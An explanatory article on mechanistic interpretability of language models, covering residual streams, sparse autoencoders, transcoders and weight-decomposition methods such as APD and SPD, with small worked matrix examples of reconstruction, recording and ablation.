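# Decomposing language models into parts: dictionary extraction, activation records and ablation

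## The three stages and what they work on

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to find out how a neural network computes its answers. Much of it now concerns language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in such a model until its predictions are good. The procedure the model follows lies in those numbers, and no programmer wrote it. To recover it, researchers often split the model into many small components, record which inputs activate each component, and remove components to see what changes. Each step yields a different kind of evidence, and it takes some care to judge which conclusions each kind supports.

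### From tokens to a prediction

Almost every large language model is a transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in terms that later interpretability papers often borrow. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding for each one. The embeddings are the starting state of the residual stream, which holds one vector per token position. Every later layer adds its result to this stream, and the layers pass information to each other only through it.

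An attention layer carries information from one position to another, using several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors of that position and every earlier one, and converts the match scores into proportions that sum to 1. It then averages the positions' value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. For example, in the text "the princess lost", attention can bring a signal from "princess" forward to the position of "lost", where it favours "her" over "his" as the next word. *Paper Summary*, in which the interpretability company Goodfire describes its work on a small model, shows what seems to be such a route.

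An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) follows, and works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual-stream vector by a first matrix, passes each resulting number through a fixed curve that keeps negative values close to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector that it adds back. The numbers between the two matrices are the activations of the layer's neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

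p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Apart from a rescaling step before each layer, the state of the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and all attention and MLP outputs so far. Researchers can therefore study what a single term contributes, and can subtract it. Elhage and colleagues start with the simplest case, a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. This model predicts from the current token alone, so the best it can learn is a table of which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). Any better prediction has to come from what the layers add.

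Weights, or parameters, are the entries of a model's matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every text. Activations are the numbers that the model computes from a particular input, such as its queries, its neuron values and the residual stream. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small model with about 67 million weights. The model's residual stream holds 768 numbers per position, and it has four attention layers of six heads each, four MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. Embedding and unembedding aside, the decomposed weights are in 24 matrices: a query, key, value and output matrix for each attention layer and two matrices for each MLP layer.

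### How a matrix reads and writes

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices, and the simplest useful matrix is one of rank one. It is the product u vᵀ of two vectors, with the entry u_i v_j in row i and column j. Applied to an input x it gives

(u vᵀ) x = u (v · x)

The dot product v · x is a number that is positive when the angle between x and v is less than 90°, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle is greater than 90°. The output is this number times u, so it always lies along u. Researchers therefore say the matrix reads along v and writes along u. With v = (1, 1) and u = (0, 5), the input (2, 1) gives a dot product of 3 and an output of (0, 15). The input (1, −1) gives a dot product of 0 and an output of (0, 0).

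Every weight matrix W is a sum of rank-one matrices uvᵀ, so Wx is the sum of many small operations, each of which reads v · x from the input and writes that multiple of u. Bushnaq and colleagues call each rank-one matrix a subcomponent. Doubling u and halving v leaves a subcomponent unchanged, so the separate lengths of u and v are arbitrary. To make subcomponents comparable, they define a subcomponent's activation as ‖u‖ (v · x), the signed length of the vector it writes. They also allow more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. There are reasons to think that networks represent things in directions that are not all at right angles to each other, in which case the extra subcomponents can be useful.

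### Why researchers looked past neurons and heads

A network already has parts of its own, such as neurons, attention heads and layers. Each neuron has a direction it reads (its row of the first MLP matrix) and a direction it writes (its column of the second), and early interpretability work studied neurons one by one. This approach put many researchers off because a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The most famous case, recounted in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites evidence that attention heads are polysemantic too. It adds that whole layers seem too coarse a unit, and that some representations may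 span several layers.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by using overlapping directions. (A feature is, loosely, some property of the input that the network represents; Sharkey and colleagues note that a satisfactory formal definition is still missing.) For example, only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but a network could store three features along directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. If two features are present, each with strength 1, each reads as only 0.5. The scheme therefore works as long as features seldom occur together. There is far more room in hundreds of dimensions, because a great many directions can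 be nearly at right angles to each other.

Elhage and colleagues had a reason to expect such crowding in the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one. It is less clear whether the neurons themselves are crowded in this way. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition only in the stream, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference. The verdict against neurons as units of analysis led much of the field to extract new components instead of using the ones already in the architecture. That verdict is now in dispute, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, are among those who find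 neurons usable.

### Decomposition, recording and ablation

Decomposition produces a dictionary, the full set of extracted components. Some methods, such as sparse autoencoders, learn it from activations, and others split the weights. In either case, the claim is that these parts make up the model, and researchers look for evidence by putting the parts back together and comparing the result with the original. A weight dictionary has to add up to the model's matrices, while an activation dictionary has to reconstruct the model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues object that activations are the inputs and outputs of the model's mechanisms, not the mechanisms themselves.

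Recording means running the model over a large body of text and noting where each component activates and how strongly. If the passages that activate a component have something in common, researchers conclude that the component responds to that kind of input. This evidence is observational, since nothing in the model changes. In ablation, researchers remove a component, or replace its contribution with a neutral value such as its average, and run the same text again. If the output changes, they conclude that the model relies on that component. This evidence comes from intervention. Other surveys make the same distinction. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) sorts the field's methods into observation-based and intervention-based ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) treats observation as a source of hypotheses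 and intervention as the way to test them.

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing the components and validating the descriptions. Their decomposition step is the same as here, but the other two do not correspond exactly to recording and ablation. A full description of a component proposes both what activates it and what effects it has when active. Recording helps identify the causes and ablation the effects. In validation, researchers check whether the description makes good predictions. They can do this with an ablation, but also by predicting the component's activations on other inputs, building a handmade replacement for it, or using the description in an engineering task. Since an ablation can either suggest a hypothesis or test one, readers have to check which it did in a given study. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field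 has often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. When a test fails, they want researchers to revise either the description or the decomposition it is based on.

### The stages on a two-by-two matrix

A "model" that consists of one small matrix is enough to run all three stages. Let W = diag(2, 1), the matrix that doubles the first number of its input and passes on the second unchanged. It splits into two rank-one parts:

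A = (2, 0) (1, 0)ᵀ and B = (0, 1) (0, 1)ᵀ

A reads the first number and writes twice its value in the first place; B reads the second number and copies it to the second place. The reconstruction is perfect, because A + B = W. On the input (3, 0), a recording shows A with an activation of 6 and B with an activation of 0. The full output is (6, 0). Removing B changes nothing, and removing A turns the output into (0, 0). Other inputs give other results:

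| Input | Full output | Output without A | Output without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (6, 0) | (0, 0) | (6, 0) |
| (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| (3, 4) | (6, 4) | (0, 4) | (6, 0) |

Perfect reconstruction does not single out A and B, however. The same matrix is also the sum of

C = ½ (2, 1) (1, 1)ᵀ and D = ½ (2, −1) (1, −1)ᵀ

On the input (3, 0), C writes (3, 1.5) and D writes (3, −1.5). These add up to the correct (6, 0), but both parts are active and the model needs both. A and B are the better split for this input because one of them produces the whole output. C and D are better for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), since each input activates only one of them but activates both A and B. Which split uses fewer active parts therefore depends on the inputs the model receives, and we can't determine it from the weights alone.

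A subcomponent can also be active on an input without the model relying on it. Suppose that a second layer follows W and reads only the first number. On the input (3, 4), B has an activation of 4, so a recording would list this input as one to which B responds. Yet removing B has no effect on the final result, because the next layer does not read what B writes. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish two meanings of "active". The first is the subcomponent activation defined above, which is local. The second is causal importance, a predicted value from 0 to 1 for whether the model needs the subcomponent on a given token. A subcomponent can interact strongly with its input and still have low causal importance if later parts of the model suppress its effect.

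### Measuring a change in the output

For a real language model the output is a probability distribution over tokens, and researchers measure damage to it in two main ways. One is cross-entropy loss, which compares the prediction with the text. At each position the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average it over many positions. Lower is better, and a loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. The intact model of Bushnaq and colleagues has a loss of 2.71 on held-out text, about what a model would score if it always divided its probability equally among 15 tokens that included the correct one.

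KL divergence compares two predictions with each other and leaves the text out of it. If P is the original model's distribution and Q the altered model's, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

which is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they move apart.

The small matrix shows why the choice of measure matters. Treat its output (6, 0) as logits for a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no". Softmax gives "yes" a probability of 0.9975. Without part A, the logits are (0, 0) and each token gets 0.5. The KL divergence between the two predictions is about 0.68. If the next token in the text is "yes", removing A raises the loss from 0.002 to 0.69, as expected after damage. If it is "no", the loss falls from 6.00 to 0.69, and the removal looks like an improvement. The model's behaviour has changed by the same amount in both cases. Such gains and losses can partly cancel when the loss is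 averaged over a long text, so a nearly unchanged loss is weaker evidence of unchanged behaviour than a KL divergence near zero. Bushnaq and colleagues use KL divergence to train their decomposition and report both measures.

### Necessity and sufficiency

On a given input, a component is necessary if removing it changes the output. A set of components is sufficient if it reproduces the output without the rest. For the input (3, 0), A is both necessary and sufficient, and B is neither. For (3, 4), A and B are both necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. If two components are redundant, so that either could produce the output alone, each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

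Bushnaq and colleagues require more than this plain kind of sufficiency. In their scheme, the causally important components must suffice no matter which of the unimportant ones are kept with them, wholly or partly. For example, suppose one component adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so the remaining components are sufficient in the plain sense, and a researcher might conclude that the pair has no effect. But removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so both count as important under the stricter rule.

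Both terms need their conditions stated. Removing a part of a real model seldom leaves the output exactly the same, so "changes the output" needs a threshold on the KL divergence or the loss. The conclusion also depends on the inputs, as the table shows for A and B, and on how the component is removed, since setting its contribution to zero and replacing it with its average can give different results.

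## Dictionaries learned from activations

Decomposing a real model requires a method that finds thousands of components automatically. The method that made extraction, recording and ablation a common routine decomposes the model's activations rather than its weights. Researchers run a language model over a large body of text and, for every token, save the vector at one chosen place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 20. They then train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each vector from a few active parts. Each part is called a latent. Many papers call it a "feature", but they also use that word for whatever the model itself represents, so readers have to distinguish the two meanings.

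### Encoding and rebuilding a vector

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the autoencoder's two steps as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the saved activation vector. The encoder takes the dot product of x with one reading direction per latent (the rows of W_enc), adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero and leaves none negative. This gives the code f(x), which has far more entries than x but only a few above zero. The decoder multiplies each entry by that latent's writing direction (a column of W_dec). The rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of these products and a second bias, so only a few dictionary directions contribute to it.

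Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to lower the average of

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and the constant λ sets how much error to accept for a sparser code. Without the penalty, a dictionary this large could rebuild every vector exactly in many ways, much as the small matrix W had more than one exact split. Neither term measures whether a latent makes sense to a person or what the model does with x in later layers, so researchers have to check both afterwards.

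### Three ways to keep the code sparse

Researchers want to limit L0, the number of active latents, but it is hard to train on because it changes in whole steps. A small adjustment to the weights usually leaves L0 unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the L1 penalty instead, which is the sum of the numbers in the code. Their σ was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. L1 has a slope that training can follow, but it penalizes the strength of the latents as well as their number, so training pushes every value below what the best reconstruction needs. Halving every number in the code and doubling the length of every writing direction also halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually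 fix the length of the writing directions at 1.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their TopK rule keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 in advance, so the autoencoder trains only on reconstruction error. The drawback is that simple and complicated tokens get the same k. A variant, BatchTopK, divides a budget across a whole batch of tokens. The choice of k can greatly affect the results. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, cite a synthetic test with 128 known directions in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 and 23.4% at k = 50.

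Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold θ. Values above θ pass through unchanged, and all others become zero. They penalize L0 directly. For any single input, a small change in θ almost never changes the loss, but the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly because some inputs always lie close to the threshold. They estimate the slope of this average from the inputs that fall in a narrow window around θ.

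A dictionary of three directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), shows how the rules differ. Suppose we use the same directions for reading and writing, as Cunningham and colleagues did. The vector x = (3, 4) is 5 times the third direction, so the ideal code is (0, 0, 5). But the third direction overlaps with the other two, so the dot products of x with the three directions are 3, 4 and 5.

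| Rule | Code | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | (3, 4, 5) | (6, 8) | 25 |
| ReLU, bias of −4 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 16 |
| TopK, k = 1 | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 4.5 | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 |

With ReLU alone, the two overlapping latents stay active, and the rebuilt vector is twice as long as it should be. A bias of −4 removes them but also lowers the correct latent by 4. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this because they select latents without changing their strengths. An L1 penalty causes an error even when only the correct latent is active. If that latent has strength c, the loss is (5 − c)² + λc, which is lowest at c = 5 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 training would settle on 4.5 instead of 5.

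Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU dictionaries reconstructed activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B at least as well as TopK dictionaries did at equal sparsity. Randomly chosen latents from the two kinds of dictionary were about equally interpretable.

### From small models to GPT-4

Sparse dictionary learning dates back to the 1990s. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The latents they learned scored higher on an automated interpretability test than the stream's own dimensions or directions found by standard statistical methods, but the advantage nearly disappeared by the last layer.

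Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. One latent responded to Arabic script. They found no neuron that did the same; the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

In 2024 researchers extended the method to large models. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4 over 40 billion tokens. A major obstacle at this size was dead latents, which stop activating during training and never recover. An earlier dictionary of 34 million latents had only 12 million live ones. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With these changes, only 7%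 of their latents were dead. Later that year *Llama Scope* (2024) applied TopK autoencoders to the open model Llama-3.1-8B.

A larger dictionary is not necessarily better. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct perfectly by giving every possible vector its own latent, and that such a dictionary would have no structure worth studying. In practice, larger dictionaries also tend to split broad latents into narrower ones.

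### Transcoders imitate a layer

An autoencoder trained on one set of vectors can show what they contain, but not how the model computes the next set from them. A latent before an MLP connects to a latent after it through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of an early latent for Polish surnames that helps to activate a later one. A test on a single text can establish this connection for that text, but it can't show whether English surnames would have the same effect or whether Polish surnames always do.

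Their remedy, published in 2024, keeps the architecture of the autoencoder and changes the target. A transcoder takes the vector that enters an MLP layer and predicts the vector that comes out:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

L(x) = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i(x)

If transcoders replace the MLPs, latent i in one layer makes a direct contribution to latent j in a later layer at the same position of

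z_i(x) (d_i · e_j)

where d_i is the direction that i writes and e_j the direction that j reads. Only the first factor depends on the input. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 4 always adds 2 to the input of latent j, whatever the text. The same calculation works with token embeddings in place of d_i. For one latent in the small model GPT-2, the tokens with the highest scores included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", so Dunefsky and colleagues could guess that it responds to Polish and similar surnames without running any text. They also sorted 50 transcoder latents and 50 autoencoder latents without knowing which were which, and judged 41 and 38 of them interpretable.

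A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea to all MLPs at once. In the version of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ sums over all layers up to it:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{m ≤ ℓ} W_dec(m→ℓ) a_m

where a_m holds the latent activations at layer m. One latent can then stand for something that would otherwise need a separate latent at each layer, which shortens the chains that researchers have to follow. The loss adds up the squared errors of all layers and a penalty of tanh(c ‖w_i‖ a_i) for each latent, where w_i joins all its writing directions into one vector and c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very active latent costs hardly more than a fairly active one, and the penalty comes closer to a count than L1 does.

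Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million latents on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a smaller, 18-layer model, they replaced all the MLPs with the transcoder. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a test set that left out easy predictions. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy with an L0 of 79.

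### Why attention is harder

A transcoder can approximate an MLP because an MLP works on one position at a time. An attention head also computes how much to draw from each earlier position. Once those proportions are known, the rest of its computation is linear. The proportions are the hard part because queries and keys both come from the residual stream, which makes each attention score a sum over pairs of latents, one from each position. If each position has a hundred active latents, there are 10,000 pairs to consider for each head and each pair of positions. The computation may also be spread over several heads.

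Dunefsky and colleagues and Ameisen and colleagues get around this by recording the attention proportions on a given text and treating them as constants. Their graphs can then show what information moved, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt". Their graph attributes Claude's prediction of "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but omits the more interesting step of finding the word that followed "Aunt" last time. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that marks the correct option, but omits how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

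*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) mentions attempts to fill the gap with autoencoders trained on attention outputs or the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues cite the difficulty as one reason for decomposing weights, where the same method applies to both attention and MLP layers.

### Representations or computation

Despite these gaps, both kinds of dictionary are widely used in 2026. Hanna and colleagues' software traces transcoder circuits in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for cross-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses ready-made transcoders for the Qwen-3 models, each with 163,840 latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders. They conclude that separate evidence is needed for each of four achievements: recovering a known structure, giving a latent a meaningful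 label, identifying a mechanism and being useful for a task. Simpler methods have often done better on practical tasks.

These methods extract a list of directions in activation space and a rule for how active each one is. The list depends on where in the model the activations are taken, the texts used, the size of the dictionary and the sparsity setting. The second network computes each latent's activation, and that number need not appear anywhere in the model. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that latents could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that the model never uses. They addressed this concern with ablations. When they removed the latent for Arabic script, the model predicted Arabic characters less well.

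*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, generalises this worry. It argues that autoencoders are likely to find "features of the activations" rather than "features of the model". Suppose a model represents blue and red squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. Each of the four properties has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to the others. A dictionary of properties needs two latents for a blue square, each with strength 1, so L0 is 2 and the L1 penalty is 2. A dictionary of the four combinations needs one latent of strength 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild the vector perfectly, but training will arrive at the combinations because both penalties are lower. The activations alone don't reveal that the later layers read colour and shape separately.

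Bushnaq and colleagues also object that the second network has a different functional form from the model, which is true of transcoders too. For example, each neuron's value in the gated MLPs of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models is the product of two numbers, both computed from the input, as Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) describe in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A standard transcoder latent instead has one reading direction and a cut-off at zero. A researcher who finds a strong connection between two latents therefore can't point to the weights that produce it, which makes it hard to plan an edit or to predict what the model will do on other kinds of text.

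Defenders can reply that a transcoder is trained on what a layer does to its input, so it models a computation and not just a set of vectors. The Apollo post partly concedes this by listing transcoders among the methods that use more information about the model, but it expresses doubt that any standard version can handle all its examples. A reader commenting on the post defends activations on other grounds, arguing that the same weights could be safe on one kind of data and unsafe on another, so we can't determine whether a model is safe from its weights alone.

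The reply depends on how closely the substitute imitates the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the fixed connections between latents belong to the substitute and describe the model only to the extent that the two agree. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a transcoder with zero error on its training text might have learned a different function from the model's and could fail on unfamiliar inputs.

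Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the agreement more directly by comparing Jacobians, which describe how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian resembled the MLP's mainly where its latents were near-copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. Such latents accounted for about half of all latent activity in the late layers of the models they studied. The other latents matched the layer's computation poorly and varied more between training runs, so the defenders' case is strongest where the latents nearly copy neurons the model already had. But the other latents did pick out things that no neuron did. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether each detector responded to its phrase in the text that activated it most. The transcoder latents passed this check for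 75.6% of the phrases, and the neurons for almost none.

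## Dictionaries extracted from the weights

Weight decomposition does without a substitute network. The parts it extracts are pieces of the model's own matrices, so they can add up to the model exactly. The trouble is that there are endlessly many ways to split a matrix exactly. The 2-by-2 identity matrix I, which returns every input unchanged, is the sum of two rank-one parts:

I = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, with e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1)

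It is also the sum of the matching parts for any rotated pair of directions:

I = r₁r₁ᵀ + r₂r₂ᵀ, with r₁ = (cos θ, sin θ) and r₂ = (−sin θ, cos θ)

The diagonal entries of the second sum are cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and the off-diagonal entries cancel. Every angle θ therefore gives an exact split, and the matrix alone doesn't determine which angle to use. Other matrices can also be split in many ways. If the columns of U are the writing directions and the columns of V are the reading directions, then W = UVᵀ, and (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ) also equals W for every invertible R.

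Allowing more parts than dimensions adds still more splits. Take three directions 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The identity is also

I = ⅔ (d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + d₃d₃ᵀ)

### Why singular value decomposition does not settle it

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts. It requires the reading directions to be at right angles to each other, and the writing directions too:

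W = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

The singular values σ_i give the strengths of the parts. If they all differ, the split is unique apart from signs. For the identity they are all 1, so every rotated pair gives a valid split and SVD does not determine which one to use.

Even when SVD gives a unique decomposition, it may not be the useful one, because SVD depends only on the matrix and not on the inputs the model receives. For the earlier matrix diag(2, 1), SVD always gives A and B, which read one coordinate each, even if C and D would need fewer active parts on every input the model receives.

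The right angles also limit the number of parts to the rank of the matrix. Suppose a small network compresses three inputs into two numbers with a matrix M whose columns are d₁, d₂ and d₃, and that only one input is non-zero at a time. M has rank two, so SVD returns two parts, and at least two of the three inputs need both. If M is split into three parts instead, one per column, each input needs only one. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) found a similar advantage in a toy transformer, where a learned decomposition needed fewer parts than a low-rank approximation built with SVD.

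To choose among the splits, researchers assume that a model needs only a few of its mechanisms on any one input. They then search for parts that add up to the weights, with as few as possible needed for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues compare the result to an SVD that allows more parts than the matrix's rank and accounts for the effects on later layers.

### Components as large as the model

This line of methods began in January 2025 with Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) join all the model's weights into one vector θ and look for components P_1, P_2 and so on, each with as many entries as θ. A component can therefore span several layers. For example, a model might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over many layers. Braun and colleagues contend that one vector in this space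 implements the fact, and that researchers could remove that vector on unrelated inputs without changing the output.

The method is based on the principle that the shortest description of the data is the best one, which leads to three requirements. The components should add up to the weights (faithfulness), as few as possible should be needed on each input (minimality), and each should involve as little machinery as possible (simplicity). This kind of faithfulness is stricter than matching the model's behaviour, since different weights can produce the same behaviour.

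Each requirement becomes a loss term. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. For minimality, each training step first estimates how much every component affects the output on the current input. Measuring this exactly would take one run of the model for every combination of removed components, so Braun and colleagues use gradients, which give the effect of a very small change in each weight. They add up only the k components with the highest estimates, run the model with those weights and train the components so that the output matches the original model's. In some experiments they also match activations inside the model, because the components might otherwise reach the same output by a different computation.

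Simplicity should mean low rank, but rank, like L0, changes in whole steps. APD penalizes the singular values λ of each active component's matrices instead:

L_simplicity = Σ_active c Σ_l Σ_m |λ_c,l,m|^p, with p between 0 and 1

With p = ½, the penalty is 2 for a matrix with one nonzero singular value of 4, and 2.83 for a matrix with two nonzero singular values of 2. The penalty is therefore lower when the same total is concentrated in fewer singular values.

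Braun and colleagues demonstrated APD only on toy models, and they explained why. Every component takes as much memory as the whole model. Researchers have to choose k without knowing how many mechanisms an input needs, and the method often found the right parts only after much tuning. Gradients also poorly predict the effect of removing a component altogether. If a softmax already gives nearly all its weight to one position, small changes have almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, but a large change could still redirect the attention.

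### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), from April 2025, relies on gradients even more. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, pair each input with another one chosen at random and measure the divergence D between the model's two outputs. The gradient of D shows how a small change in each weight would move the first output towards the second or away from it. They then train two matrices to rebuild this gradient from a few directions in weight space:

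∇D ≈ V_out Λ V_in ∇D

V_in maps the gradient to one number per direction, Λ keeps the largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero, and V_out maps the result back to gradient space. The procedure resembles a sparse autoencoder trained on gradients. To test a direction v, researchers move the weights a distance δ along it, to W + δv, and see which inputs now produce different outputs.

L3D finds small changes to the model's current weights that matter for some inputs and not for others. This is a narrower aim than decomposing the weights, because L3D's directions do not have to add up to them. Chrisman and colleagues could switch off a computation completely in their simplest toy model by moving the weights far enough along a direction, but they warn that this is less straightforward in models whose outputs depend on the weights in more complicated ways.

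### Learned importance and random masks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced each of APD's three weak points. Its method, SPD, splits every matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which greatly reduces the memory it needs. Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed a 67-million-weight model with about 28 million weights in its 24 matrices, and allotted it 38,912 subcomponents. Storing these as pairs of vectors u and v takes about 121 million numbers, compared with about 1.1 trillion if they were whole-model components.

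SPD also drops the fixed k and the gradient estimates. Instead, it trains a causal importance function to predict g, the causal importance of each subcomponent on each input. The prediction sets a lower limit for the subcomponent's mask m:

m = g + (1 − g) r, with r anywhere from 0 to 1

The mask can take any value from g to 1. A g of 1 keeps the subcomponent whole, a g of 0.3 keeps at least 30% of it, and a g of 0 allows any amount of it to be removed. The predictions are correct if the model's output stays about the same for every permitted combination of masks.

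There are too many combinations to test, so SPD samples them with stochastic masks. It draws r separately for each subcomponent from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which makes m uniform between g and 1. Training reduces the difference between the masked model's output and the original's, and one random draw per step proved to be enough. This loss alone would lead the function to predict 1 for everything, since keeping every subcomponent is always safe. A second loss therefore penalizes high values of g, pushing them down until the masked model's output begins to differ from the original's. The resulting error also changes u and v so that more subcomponents can be removed on more inputs.

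It may seem simpler to remove everything unneeded at once, but that would let a false decomposition pass. Suppose that the identity matrix sits in the middle of the small network above, so that it only ever receives inputs along d₁, d₂ and d₃. A false dictionary could have one part for each direction, d₁d₁ᵀ, d₂d₂ᵀ and d₃d₃ᵀ, and call only the matching one important. These three parts add up to 1.5 I, so the dictionary also needs a filler of −0.5 I, which it calls unimportant on every input. The total is now exactly I, and one part at a time seems to suffice. For the input d₁ = (1, 0), the correct output is (1, 0):

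| Kept along with d₁d₁ᵀ | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) |
| Both other parts and the filler | (1, 0) |
| Both other parts | (1.5, 0) |
| The filler | (0.5, 0) |

The false dictionary gives the right output when all the supposedly unneeded parts are removed, and also when none are. Errors appear only between these two extremes, where random masks can detect them. The false dictionary worked because the importance function selected the part that fitted the input, and so did some of the computation itself. With random masks, the importance function can still determine which parts must be kept, but it can't ensure that the others are removed.

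Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version of the same trick. A dictionary could contain one invented component for each training text, made to produce the right output for that text, and a filler component that makes them all add up to the model's weights. It would reproduce every output, but it would be a lookup table with no relation to how the model works.

A filler that is never in use can always make the parts add up to the weights. This leaves a gap in an earlier argument by Braun and colleagues, who reasoned that weight decomposition can't keep gaining from ever finer parts, the way a transcoder can, because extra parts would stop the total from matching the weights. Requiring the parts to add up to the weights therefore protects against invented parts only if the method also ablates the unused parts in many combinations.

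Some of the original ambiguity remains. When the network needs the whole identity matrix on almost every input, training barely favors one angle over another. In a toy model of this kind, SPD found two subcomponents that add up to the identity but don't align with any particular pair of directions. Bushnaq and colleagues do not consider this a failure, because the network always needs the two together and only their sum is meaningful.

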